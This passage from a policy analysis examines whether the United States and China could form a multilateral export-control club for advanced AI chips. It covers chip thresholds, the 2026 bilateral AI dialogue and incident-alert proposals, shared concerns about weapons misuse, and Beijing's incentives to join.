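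The frozen entry would not cover products it did not describe. If the 2022 rule's separate limit on data exchange also stayed in force, Nvidia could still sell the A800, which it designed to fall below that limit. High-bandwidth memory and new kinds of chipmaking machine would need new entries. Access to rented chips over the internet might need a different kind of rule. The United States added all of these to its own controls, or extended existing rules to them, within about four years.

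Better methods would also weaken the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that developers need less and less computing to reach a given level of performance, so a chip just below the limit becomes more useful every year. They suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the thresholds. In a club with China, the panel's figures could take effect automatically unless a majority of members objected, so members wouldn't have to reach consensus on each revision.

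The founders could also choose a broader measure at the start. The American rule of November 2026 adds up the computing power of all the advanced chips in a data centre. A club that did the same for whole orders or sites would catch a buyer who replaced one powerful chip with several weaker ones. It would still need new entries for memory and machines, and China could veto those.

### Whether the two governments see a common danger

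American and Chinese leaders have discussed shared risks from AI several times in recent months. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the talks.

Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the system and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

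Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

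These statements show that both governments see some danger in AI that does not come only from the other, but not that either wants to limit chips for that reason. Trump said in Shenzhen that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but he opposed global rules that could control or stifle it. China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

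The shared interest most like the nuclear club's is stopping third parties from using AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes this as perhaps the most workable early subject for technical talks, because neither the American nor the Chinese government wants such capabilities to spread. American nuclear laboratories have tested AI models for this danger since 2024, and China's official safety framework also lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as a risk.

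A group that wanted help with a biological weapon could use a finished model on fairly few chips, so a chip club would do more to stop a third party from training its own advanced model or running one on a very large scale. The two governments would have to see that as a danger too, but so far their public statements have concentrated on incidents, testing and human control.

They would also need officials who could agree on technical limits. Asia Society finds that few people in either country have both authority and an understanding of advanced models. Earlier talks, held in Geneva in 2024, did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society expects the new process to take at least one or two years and to produce technical exchanges and limited confidence-building measures rather than a single arms control treaty.

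### Whether Beijing would join

China's interest in the existing clubs declined after its applications stalled in the 2000s, but it has since become more positive about them in public. In a white paper at the end of 2025, the government emphasised its part in the nuclear club and its contacts with the others, according to SIPRI. That suggests China might value a seat in a new club, at least if it helped to write the rules.

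China would probably ask for better access to technology in return for joining. More Nvidia chips might not be enough, because Beijing already blocks most of the ones Washington has approved. Chinese chipmakers have a greater need for advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Controls on these have done the most to limit China's production, so the United States and its allies would be giving up their strongest restrictions for some influence over Chinese exports that are still small.

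Beijing would also doubt whether an American promise would last. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported new limits on rented chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect these limits to test the improvement in relations.

American allies have their own reasons to doubt the United States. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced their contacts with foreign governments. A chip club would depend on the same officials to negotiate its control list and answer questions about refused buyers.
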